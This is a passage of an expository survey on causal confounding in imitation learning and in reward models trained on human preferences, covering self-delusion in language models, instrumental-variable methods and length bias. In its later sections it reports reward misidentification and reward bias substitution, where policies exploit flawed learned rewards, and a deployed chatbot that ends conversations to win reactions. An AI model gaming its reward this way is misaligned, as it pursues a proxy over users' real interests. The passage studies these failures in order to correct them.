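Kumor and colleagues drew 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams. In the diagram where the second action can repair the first, cloning missed the expert's average reward by 0.04 per cent with their inputs and by 0.26 per cent with every recorded variable. Both errors are far smaller than the loss of one half in the hand-built examples, so failing the test means that a loss is possible but gives little indication of its likely size.

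### Limiting what the demonstrator sees

In simulated driving, copying an expert that sees more than the student can make the student drive substantially worse. The expert is often a program with direct access to the simulator's data on every car and pedestrian, while the student has only cameras and other sensors. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) rewrote such an expert to ignore road users outside the student's view, then trained the same student on an equal amount of new data. The expert drove as well as before, but on routes of about 2 kilometres the student's driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1. On routes of about 150 metres, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9.

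Removing hidden road users from the expert's view may not explain the whole gain. The new expert also slowed down at night and in heavy rain and left more room for oncoming cars, and a cautious driver may be easier to copy safely. The approach also requires control over the demonstrator. Researchers can edit a programmed expert, but they can't undo the influence of what a human driver saw in old recordings.

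### Treating one's own guess as evidence

A learner without the hidden information could try to infer it from the trip so far, but this creates a new problem. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with an icy road. Human drivers know the weather forecast and slow down when there may be ice, so in recordings of their driving, high speed is good evidence of a dry road. A self-driving car that has learned this pattern but lacks the forecast may treat its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice, and keep going fast.

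*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on the expert's choices learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model then picks a box at random, it predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half because its choice, unlike the expert's, carries no information about what the boxes contain.

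The error can grow with every step, even against contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues describe a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. Now suppose an imitator tries arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own pull as if the expert had made it, it multiplies the odds that arm 3 is the best by

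(0.6 ÷ 0.1) × (0.25 ÷ 0.75) = 6 × ⅓ = 2

The factor of 6 comes from the choice of arm and the factor of ⅓ from the missing payout. Only the second is real evidence, so the odds should fall to a third of their previous value. Instead, they double with every failure:

| Pulls of arm 3 without a payout | Estimated chance that arm 3 is best, own choices counted | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
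| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

In one of their simulations, an imitator of this kind pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, while arm 1 was the best. The correct method treats past actions as interventions and learns only from their results. It replaces P(next action | past actions, past results) with

P(next action | do(past actions), past results)

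Imitators that used this rule tried several arms and moved towards the best one.

More demonstrations do not help, because the model already predicts the expert correctly. A better expert makes the problem worse. If the expert had pulled the best arm less than 43 per cent of the time, each failure would have correctly lowered the imitator's confidence. Vuorio and colleagues expect large delusions when the expert behaves consistently and the environment responds unpredictably, and small ones when the results of actions quickly reveal the hidden factor.

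### Do language models delude themselves?

Language models learn to predict text written by people who knew things the text leaves out. When a model writes, its own words become part of the input for the next ones. Ortega and colleagues claim that a model that treats those words like any other text will mistake its own guesses for evidence. They support this with theory and an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant keeps offering cheeseburgers after the customer has said the menu is tacos. They expect the effect to be small when the user's input is informative.

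*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a more realistic example. A model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". That guess is now part of the model's input, where it looks like a statement by someone who had looked up the author, so the model continues as if Maxwell wrote the paper.

One experiment tested a possible fix on a small network that learned to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five had a random setting that only the experts knew. After training on the experts' games, the network was far too confident that its own guesses had opened the lock. Further training on its own games, with failures labelled as such, reduced a measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate hardly changed, rising from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent.

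Ortega and colleagues warn that a model retrained on web text that includes its own writing would only confirm its delusions. The padlock network avoided this because the lock showed whether each guess was right. Douglas and colleagues suggest that training language models on their own outputs, with people or programs judging the results, may reduce self-delusion in the same way, but they did not test this on a language model.

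Later experiments show that a model's earlier output influences its later answers. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked a different question about the same subject, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. In 22 models, the inserted word shifted the second answer, although the model had not chosen that word and so the word contained no information about chess. But the main version of the test had the model play a survey respondent, and people are usually consistent, so the shift need not be a mistake.

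In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task with right answers: looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. The researchers put wrong totals into the record of the models' earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. This result doesn't quite fit the theory of Ortega and colleagues, because the list was in the prompt, so no fact was hidden. However, a model could treat the errors as evidence that it is continuing a careless writer's work, and Sinha and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

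Models that reason at length before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. This could be because such models are usually trained a lot on their own outputs, as Douglas and colleagues would recommend, or because they work through each step afresh. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

False belief can't be the only cause of these errors. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that in an arithmetic puzzle, wrong drafts hurt some models even after the models had correctly judged the drafts to be wrong. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it did without a draft, while Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than without one. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the broader idea that errors must accumulate in long texts, pointing out that models routinely correct themselves midway. Self-delusion therefore plausibly contributes to some language model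 errors, but no experiment here separates it from simple imitation of the input.

### Asking the expert or exploring

Ortega and colleagues propose a procedure, similar to DAgger, in which the learner acts during training while an expert who knows the hidden factor says what the right action would have been. The learner's actions then no longer reflect the expert's knowledge, so it stops treating them as evidence about the hidden factor. Recordings alone can't replace the expert. When the learner departs from the recorded action, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and another recording that contains the learner's action may come from a trip with different hidden conditions.

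Vuorio and colleagues have the learner explore instead of relying on the expert's answers. The learner first acts in the environment and trains a network to infer the hidden factor from how the environment responds. Since the learner doesn't know the hidden factor, its actions can't reveal it, and the network learns to rely on the responses alone. They then apply this network to the expert's recordings and train a policy to copy the expert's actions given the inferred factor. A car trained this way would judge how icy the road is from how its wheels grip.

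Vuorio and colleagues tested the method on a lunar lander with two controls that might be swapped, a running robot with an unknown target speed, and a four-legged robot with an unknown destination. It clearly outperformed ordinary cloning with a memory, matched DAgger in two of the tasks and came close in the third. However, it assumes that the hidden factor stays the same throughout an episode. It also requires practice in the real environment or a good simulator, and practising on real ice is dangerous. They prove that this practice is unnecessary if every recording includes every action in every situation infinitely often, but real recordings are finite.

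### Factors that the expert doesn't see either

Some hidden factors influence the recorded action without the expert's knowledge. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* gives the example of airline tickets. Experts set a profit margin using their knowledge of seasons and events, which the data omit. Fluctuating operating costs, which the experts don't know either, then change the final price. A good imitator should infer the season and ignore the cost fluctuations. The paper writes the recorded action as

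aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜᵒ) + uₜᵋ

where π_E is the expert's policy, sₜ the recorded state, uₜᵒ what only the expert sees, and uₜᵋ the noise that nobody sees. The noise also affects the state, so a clone confuses it with the expert's response to the state.

The remedy is an instrumental variable, a standard tool in economics. An instrument is a recorded quantity that influences the input, has no connection with the hidden noise, and affects the output only through the input. If noise from k steps ago is unrelated to today's noise, the history up to that point, hₜ₋ₖ, can serve as the instrument. The learner looks for a policy π_h whose errors are zero on average given that older history:

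E[aₜ − π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

The algorithm, DML-IL, first trains a model to predict the last k steps from the older history. It then trains the policy on these predicted steps, which no longer contain the link between the current noise and the current state.

In a simulated ticket market, ordinary behavioral cloning did about as badly as random pricing, whether or not the policy had a memory. ResiduIL, an earlier instrumental-variable method, removed the noise but could not infer the season. DML-IL did best in this market and on three simulated robots. Its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, and when the noise lasted 20 steps, it performed similarly to ResiduIL in the ticket market.

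DML-IL doesn't need to query an expert or explore, but it depends on strong assumptions. The noise must be additive in the action, and the user must know how long it lasts, which the data can't confirm. The paper advises against using the method in much of healthcare, where hidden factors rarely act so simply. The policy also uses the whole history, including past actions, to infer what the expert saw. Once the policy is deployed, those actions are the imitator's own, and the equation does not treat them as interventions, so self-delusion remains possible.

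| Remedy | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Choose inputs with the π-backdoor criterion | A correct causal diagram | No set of inputs passes |
| Limit the demonstrator to the learner's view | Control over the demonstrator | Only old recordings exist |
| Ask the expert during training | An expert on call who knows the hidden factor | Queries are too expensive or too slow |
| Let the imitator explore | A safe environment to practise in | The hidden factor changes during an episode |
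| Use older history as an instrument | Additive noise that fades within a known time | The noise lasts long or acts in complex ways |

Most of these methods are a poor fit for the tail light. The light changes from second to second, which violates the exploration method's main assumption. The driver also sees the light, so it isn't the kind of noise that an instrument removes. A driver could correct the program during training, but the finished program would still have to guess whenever the light carried information that the traffic did not. A forward-facing camera would solve the problem if the program had one both in training and on the road.

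## Reward models trained on human preferences

The driving programs learned by copying what people did. Developers of language models also use what people say they prefer. A person sees a prompt x and two answers, y and y′, and picks the better one. A reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, then learns to give the chosen answer the higher score r(x, y). The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

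P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores affect these chances, so adding 10 points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing.

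In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model is the policy, its answers are the actions and the score is the reward. A penalty of strength β keeps it close to the original model, π₀. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best policy under this penalty:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) ÷ β )

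If the reward model overrates one kind of answer by b points, the policy's odds of giving it instead of a correctly rated answer rise by a factor of exp(b ÷ β). With β at 0.5, an error of 1 point multiplies those odds by about seven.

A policy trained with a reward model is trained to maximize that model's scores, so an error in the scores is an error in the policy's goal. The hospital's program, by contrast, had the right goal but was wrong about a drug.

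### When the person who asks is also the judge

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe a way confounding can enter this process, which they say earlier work on preference learning had not addressed. They treat the data like a drug trial in which the treatment is the prompt together with both answers, and the outcome is the person's choice. A reward model should predict what people would choose for any prompt and any pair of answers, but the data contain only their choices for the combinations they saw.

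Three assumptions close this gap. Consistency means that the recorded choice is the one the person would make if assigned that prompt and pair of answers. The other two, unconfoundedness and positivity, are also used in off-policy learning. Unconfoundedness here means that the people who judge one kind of text do not differ systematically from those who judge another. Positivity means that every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

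Positivity cannot realistically hold for whole texts, since nearly every text is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with two assumptions about features such as topic, accuracy and tone. Latent sufficiency means that a limited set of features determines the reward. Latent positivity means that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing. A reward model can then score a new answer based on old ones with the same features.

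Unconfoundedness fails when people write their own prompts. In the paper's example, users who are medical experts ask about niche topics, which leads to answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers more than other people do. If the data don't record expertise, it is an unobserved confounder.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that 1,000 people each ask one question and choose between a technical answer and a plain one. The 300 experts ask 200 niche questions and 100 common ones, and the other 700 ask 50 niche questions and 650 common ones. Each person's preference for technical or plain answers is the same whatever the topic.

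| Share who prefer the technical answer | Niche question | Common question |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 90% |
| Other people | 20% | 20% |
| Record, everyone judges their own question | 76% | 29% |
| Record, questions assigned at random | 41% | 41% |

A reward model learns from the third row to score technical answers 1.15 points higher than plain ones on niche questions. With random assignment, plain answers would score 0.36 points higher on both kinds of question.

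Whether 76 per cent is the wrong figure depends on who will use the model. If the same people keep asking the same questions, four in five niche questions will still come from experts, and technical answers will suit most of those who ask. The model that wrote the recorded answers presumably saw only the prompt, which was also recorded. By Bareinboim and colleagues' result on policies with recorded inputs, the comparison between two answers to one prompt is then unconfounded for the kind of people who write that prompt. The reward model fails when the prompt no longer indicates the trait, for instance when newly diagnosed patients ask niche questions about their own disease. They will get technical answers, although 80 per cent of them would prefer plain ones. This failure requires a change in users, unlike that of the hospital's program, which failed with the same mix of patients as before.

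The problem is more serious if the answering model had information that the reward model lacks. An assistant might use a person's profile or earlier conversations to give experts more technical answers. If the preference data leave out that information, expertise influences both the answers and the verdicts even when the prompt is the same, as severity did in the hospital example.

### Varying the link between prompt and objective

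To test the effect of such a link, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that combines requests for help, with responses judged by helpfulness, and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, with responses judged by harmlessness. They worked with a version in which other researchers had added synthetic labels that judge each example by the other objective. This let them set ρ, the share of training examples in which the prompt type matches the judging objective. At ρ = 0.5 the two are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 they always match, as in the original data.

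They compared three reward models, each trained on 30,000 comparisons. The base model receives the judge's objective as an extra input. The multihead model extracts features from the text without receiving the objective, then passes them to a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model adds a network trained to predict the objective from those features, while the feature extractor is trained to make that prediction fail. The aim is to remove traces of the prompt type that don't affect the verdict.

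The table gives the percentage of unseen comparisons that each model predicted correctly, averaged over five runs. Guessing would score 50.

| ρ | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Base, matched | Multihead, matched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| 0.6 | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 61.3 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
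| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| 0.8 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

As the link between prompt type and objective tightens, accuracy falls on mismatched examples and rises on matched ones. A developer with the original data could test only on matched examples, so the most strongly linked data would seem to produce the best reward model. The adversarial model helps most at ρ = 0.8, where it beats the base model by 4.6 points on mismatched examples. At ρ = 1 it is the worst of the three, because the data contain no case where prompt type and objective differ.

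All three models were given the judge's objective, so the confounder was recorded. The experiment measures the poor coverage that remains even then, with few or no examples of judges whose objective was helpfulness assessing harmful prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that developers usually can't observe users' objectives. They suggest asking people for their reasons or inferring objectives from demographics and past behaviour. They did not train a policy on any of the reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

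### Who judges whose prompts

Assigning prompts to judges at random removes the path from the user's trait to the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this the gold standard but name no common dataset that does it. HH-RLHF instead ties the type of prompt completely to the objective. UltraFeedback, another widely used dataset, avoids the path by using an AI model to score all the answers on the same criteria. The judge's traits therefore can't vary with the prompt, although the judge has biases of its own.

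Paying workers to judge strangers' prompts does not separate expertise from topic if the company sends the medical questions to doctors. Random assignment has a drawback too, because in the invented example it would lead the reward model to favour plain answers even to niche questions, most of which come from experts. A developer who also recorded expertise could estimate each group's rate separately, at 90 and 20 per cent, and tailor answers to each group.

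### Features that occur together

A reward model can also learn to reward the wrong feature when one person judges every answer. Complete answers tend to be long, so a judge who chooses complete answers will also tend to choose long ones. The data contain too few short, complete answers and long, incomplete ones to separate the effects of length and completeness. This is a failure of latent positivity, and it doesn't depend on any trait of the judge.

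Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on UltraFeedback, using its truthfulness and instruction-following scores. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, and selected training pairs to set the correlation between the two scores. A pair can show which feature matters more only if one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. If the differences in scores are normally distributed, the share of such pairs is ½ − arcsin(correlation) ÷ π.

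| Correlation in training | Informative pairs | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, features opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Across all of UltraFeedback, the correlation is 0.63. As long as some informative pairs exist, more data would eventually solve this problem, but it would not solve unobserved confounding.

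*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) examines what can happen when a robot's policy optimises a reward model's score. The study generated 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks. A known formula, rather than human judges, determined every preference.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
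|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a low value for the spoon's position relative to the mouth, instead of a small distance between them, so it gave even higher scores when the spoon went past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, where the learned reward does well on test data but produces bad behaviour when a policy optimises it. It resembles the causal misidentification of the brake light, except that the error is in the goal.

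The policies performed well on their learned rewards. Under the learned reward, the feeding policy scored 277, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 124. Li and colleagues warned of this "efficient yet misaligned" behaviour, but here it results from poor coverage and features that occur together, without any confounding.

Tien and colleagues also hid the food on the spoon from the reward model, and the robot's feeding success rate fell from 97 to 4 per cent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Hidden information caused this failure, but it was not a confounder, because the spilled food resulted from the robot's movements and did not influence them. Random errors in the preferences also made the policies worse, sometimes even though the reward model's test accuracy stayed above 99 per cent.

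### Adding reasons, or splitting the features

Judges can resolve the ambiguity by giving reasons for their preferences. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested their method, ReCouPLe, on a simulated robot arm that has to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube always had the same colour within each task, and each preference came with the reason that the cube was larger. In the test, the colours were swapped.

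The method turns the reason into a vector ψ and the recording of the robot into a vector φ, then splits φ in two:

φ = (φ · ψ ÷ |ψ|²) ψ + remainder

The part along ψ has to explain the preference. In the stricter of two versions, the remainder has to add the same amount to both recordings' scores, which stops the model from using colour to explain the choice.

On the picking task, an ordinary reward model was right in 54 per cent of the colour-swapped comparisons, and the strict version was right in 82 per cent after training on two tasks. With camera images, the ordinary model was right in only 17 per cent, so it was mostly relying on colour, while the strict version was right in 96 per cent after training on four tasks. In the version without images, giving reasons for a quarter of the comparisons was enough to reach 78 per cent. There was no benefit on pulling, one of the four tasks.

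In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, a program generated all the preferences and reasons, and the reasons were always true. But people may give a reason that sounds good instead of the real one. Reasons might also help with confounding by the user, since a reason like "it uses the terms I work with" suggests that the user is an expert, but Hwang and colleagues did not test this.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a method meant to work without reasons. It splits the internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part, which alone determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part. As in the adversarial model above, an extra network is trained to predict the preference from the non-causal part, while the representation is trained to make that prediction fail.

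In a test of CausalRM, a stock opening phrase was added to 80 per cent of the preferred answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones in the training data. On test answers where the phrase appeared at random, the standard reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on clean data, and CausalRM was only 1.7 points less accurate. It is not obvious why the method works, because the training objective moves whatever predicts the preference into the causal part, and the added phrase predicts it. The reason may be a limit on how much information the causal part can hold, in which case the word "causal" overstates what the method does.

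### When people simply disagree

Random assignment and perfect coverage would still leave real disagreement between users. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. If every pair appears equally often, the recorded choices are:

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 1.2 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 1.4 |
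| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 0.4 |

The Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score, although most people prefer A to B. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite a 2024 proof by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues that averaging over hidden differences between people amounts to using a voting rule called the Borda count. More data can't change the result, and causal corrections can't determine whose preference should count. Developers have to choose a rule or train separate reward models for different groups.

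The studies mostly test features that occur together:

| Study | Fault tested | Source of the preferences | Policy trained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, HH-RLHF | Confounding by the user, with the trait on record | People, plus synthetic labels | No |
| Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, UltraFeedback | Features that occur together | Formula applied to AI scores | No |
| Tien and colleagues | Features that occur together, noise, missing information | Known reward formula | Yes |
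| Hwang and colleagues | Features that occur together | Known rule or reward formula | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Features that occur together | Existing datasets, some with a planted phrase | Yes |

The HH-RLHF experiment also involves disagreement, since a helpful answer can be harmful, but the reward models knew which objective applied.

### Is length bias a form of confounding?

Reward models often favour long or heavily formatted answers, and some authors call this confounding. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, writes of "surface-feature confounding" from length, bullet points and a confident tone. His own diagram contradicts the term. It has an arrow from the answer to its surface features and another from those features to the estimated reward:

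```
   answer  →  length, format  →  reward model's score
```

Length is a mediator because it lies on the causal path from the answer to the score, and Fokoué himself calls it one in the same passage. To be a confounder, it would have to affect the answer.

"Confounding" is the correct word if the question is about the effect of length itself. Completeness makes an answer longer and also makes people like it more, so it confounds the relation between length and preference. The type of user can also confound this relation, if specialists ask questions that need long answers and also enjoy reading long answers. Anyone who writes "length confounds the reward" should therefore specify which effect they mean.

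Whether a feature such as length is treated as a confounder or a mediator affects the remedy. Adjusting for a confounder removes a bias, but adjusting for a mediator can remove part of the real effect, since an answer may be better because its length lets it include what the reader needs. Fokoué proposes using randomly assigned format templates as an instrument for content quality. But a format template would affect preferences through surface features, which violates his own condition for an instrument. Random templates would be better suited to measuring how much people care about format.

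A reward model's bias towards longer answers can also come from the people whose preferences it was trained on. If they choose longer answers regardless of content, a model that rewards length has learned their preferences correctly. The developers may still not want to reward length, but estimating people's choices more accurately will not remove the bias.

### Whether corrections improve the policy

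Yang and colleagues give the most direct evidence that a correction described as causal can improve a language model. They trained math policies with four reward models and checked the final answers. The table shows percentages for familiar benchmarks before the slash and for new ones after it.

| Reward model | Its accuracy on preferences | Policy's correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (before RLHF) | – | 66.9 / 80.0 |
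| Standard | 67.9 / 83.0 | 67.8 / 83.1 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 / 82.5 | 48.0 / 49.9 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 / 82.2 | 72.5 / 88.5 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 / 85.6 | 74.0 / 89.6 |

CausalRM produced the best policy, 6.2 to 6.5 points ahead of the standard reward model's. But GoalRM, which learns to recognise progress towards a goal and has no causal correction, achieved most of that gain. A reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to the policy it will produce. InfoRM predicted preferences almost as well as the standard model, but its policy solved far fewer problems than it had before RLHF.

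In open-ended dialogue, the CausalRM policy won 54.8 per cent of comparisons with the standard policy on familiar prompts and lost 12.1 per cent, with the rest tied. The judge was another language model, Qwen3-Max, which may favour some writing styles over others. In robotics, Hwang and colleagues report that policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards did about twice as well as the alternatives on a new task, though only in simulation.

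Correcting one bias can also make a policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, with a reward that subtracted points for length. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), as intended. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither trivia accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused the change.

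Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Once length no longer raises the reward, the policy exploits a related feature, in this case confidence. Phrases such as "I am not sure" add tokens, so a length penalty discourages them. Accuracy might have fallen simply because shorter answers leave less room to work something out. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but both are reasons not to treat length as a pure nuisance. The penalty is also crude, so the result may not apply to CausalRM or ReCouPLe.

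They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or removes too much, even if the tester knows the true reward. The outcome depends on the answers the policy will produce, which will differ from those in the test.

Testing the trained policy and measuring other features as well as the corrected one would show whether the bias had shifted to another feature. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), using two or more different starting models. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none had done enough to rule out a shift. In five, the policy's quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-tests. Another 12 reported a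 better policy but not what happened to the other features, and the remaining 13 did not measure the policy's quality at all.

### What happens in deployed systems

No published study appears to measure confounding by the user in a deployed system. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) does study a deployed chatbot, using a reward model that predicts whether users will react to a message with a "Love" symbol. The developers randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot that gave this reward different weights, and each version answered at least a million prompts. Love reactions increased with the weight, but the version with the highest weight began to end conversations unnecessarily.

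Random assignment makes this a fair comparison of the three versions. But everyone still reacted to answers to their own prompts, so the comparison can't show whether the reward model had treated certain users' tastes as answer quality.

Ordinary usage logs may be unable to settle such questions. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results, but perceives them inaccurately. The user recognises a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v, so an option that really succeeds at a rate of μ seems to succeed at a rate of

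uμ + v(1 − μ)

If u is 0.8 and v is 0, an option that works half the time seems to a biased user to work 40 per cent of the time. An unbiased user whose option actually works 40 per cent of the time will behave in exactly the same way, so an observer who sees only their choices cannot tell the two users apart.

Biechy and colleagues prove that an intervention can reveal a different bias, confirmation bias, in which users dismiss failures of an option they already trust. If the system makes that option fail several times in a row, an unbiased user will abandon it, while a biased user will keep choosing it. The test does not work for the user with u = 0.8 and v = 0, who recognises every failure. The results come from theory and simulations, and few companies would deliberately make their product fail.

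Confounding by the user would be easier to measure. A company could ask a random sample of users to judge two answers to a stranger's prompt, and compare their choices with those of the person who wrote the prompt. In the invented example, 76 per cent of the people who asked niche questions would choose the technical answer, compared with 41 per cent of the random sample.
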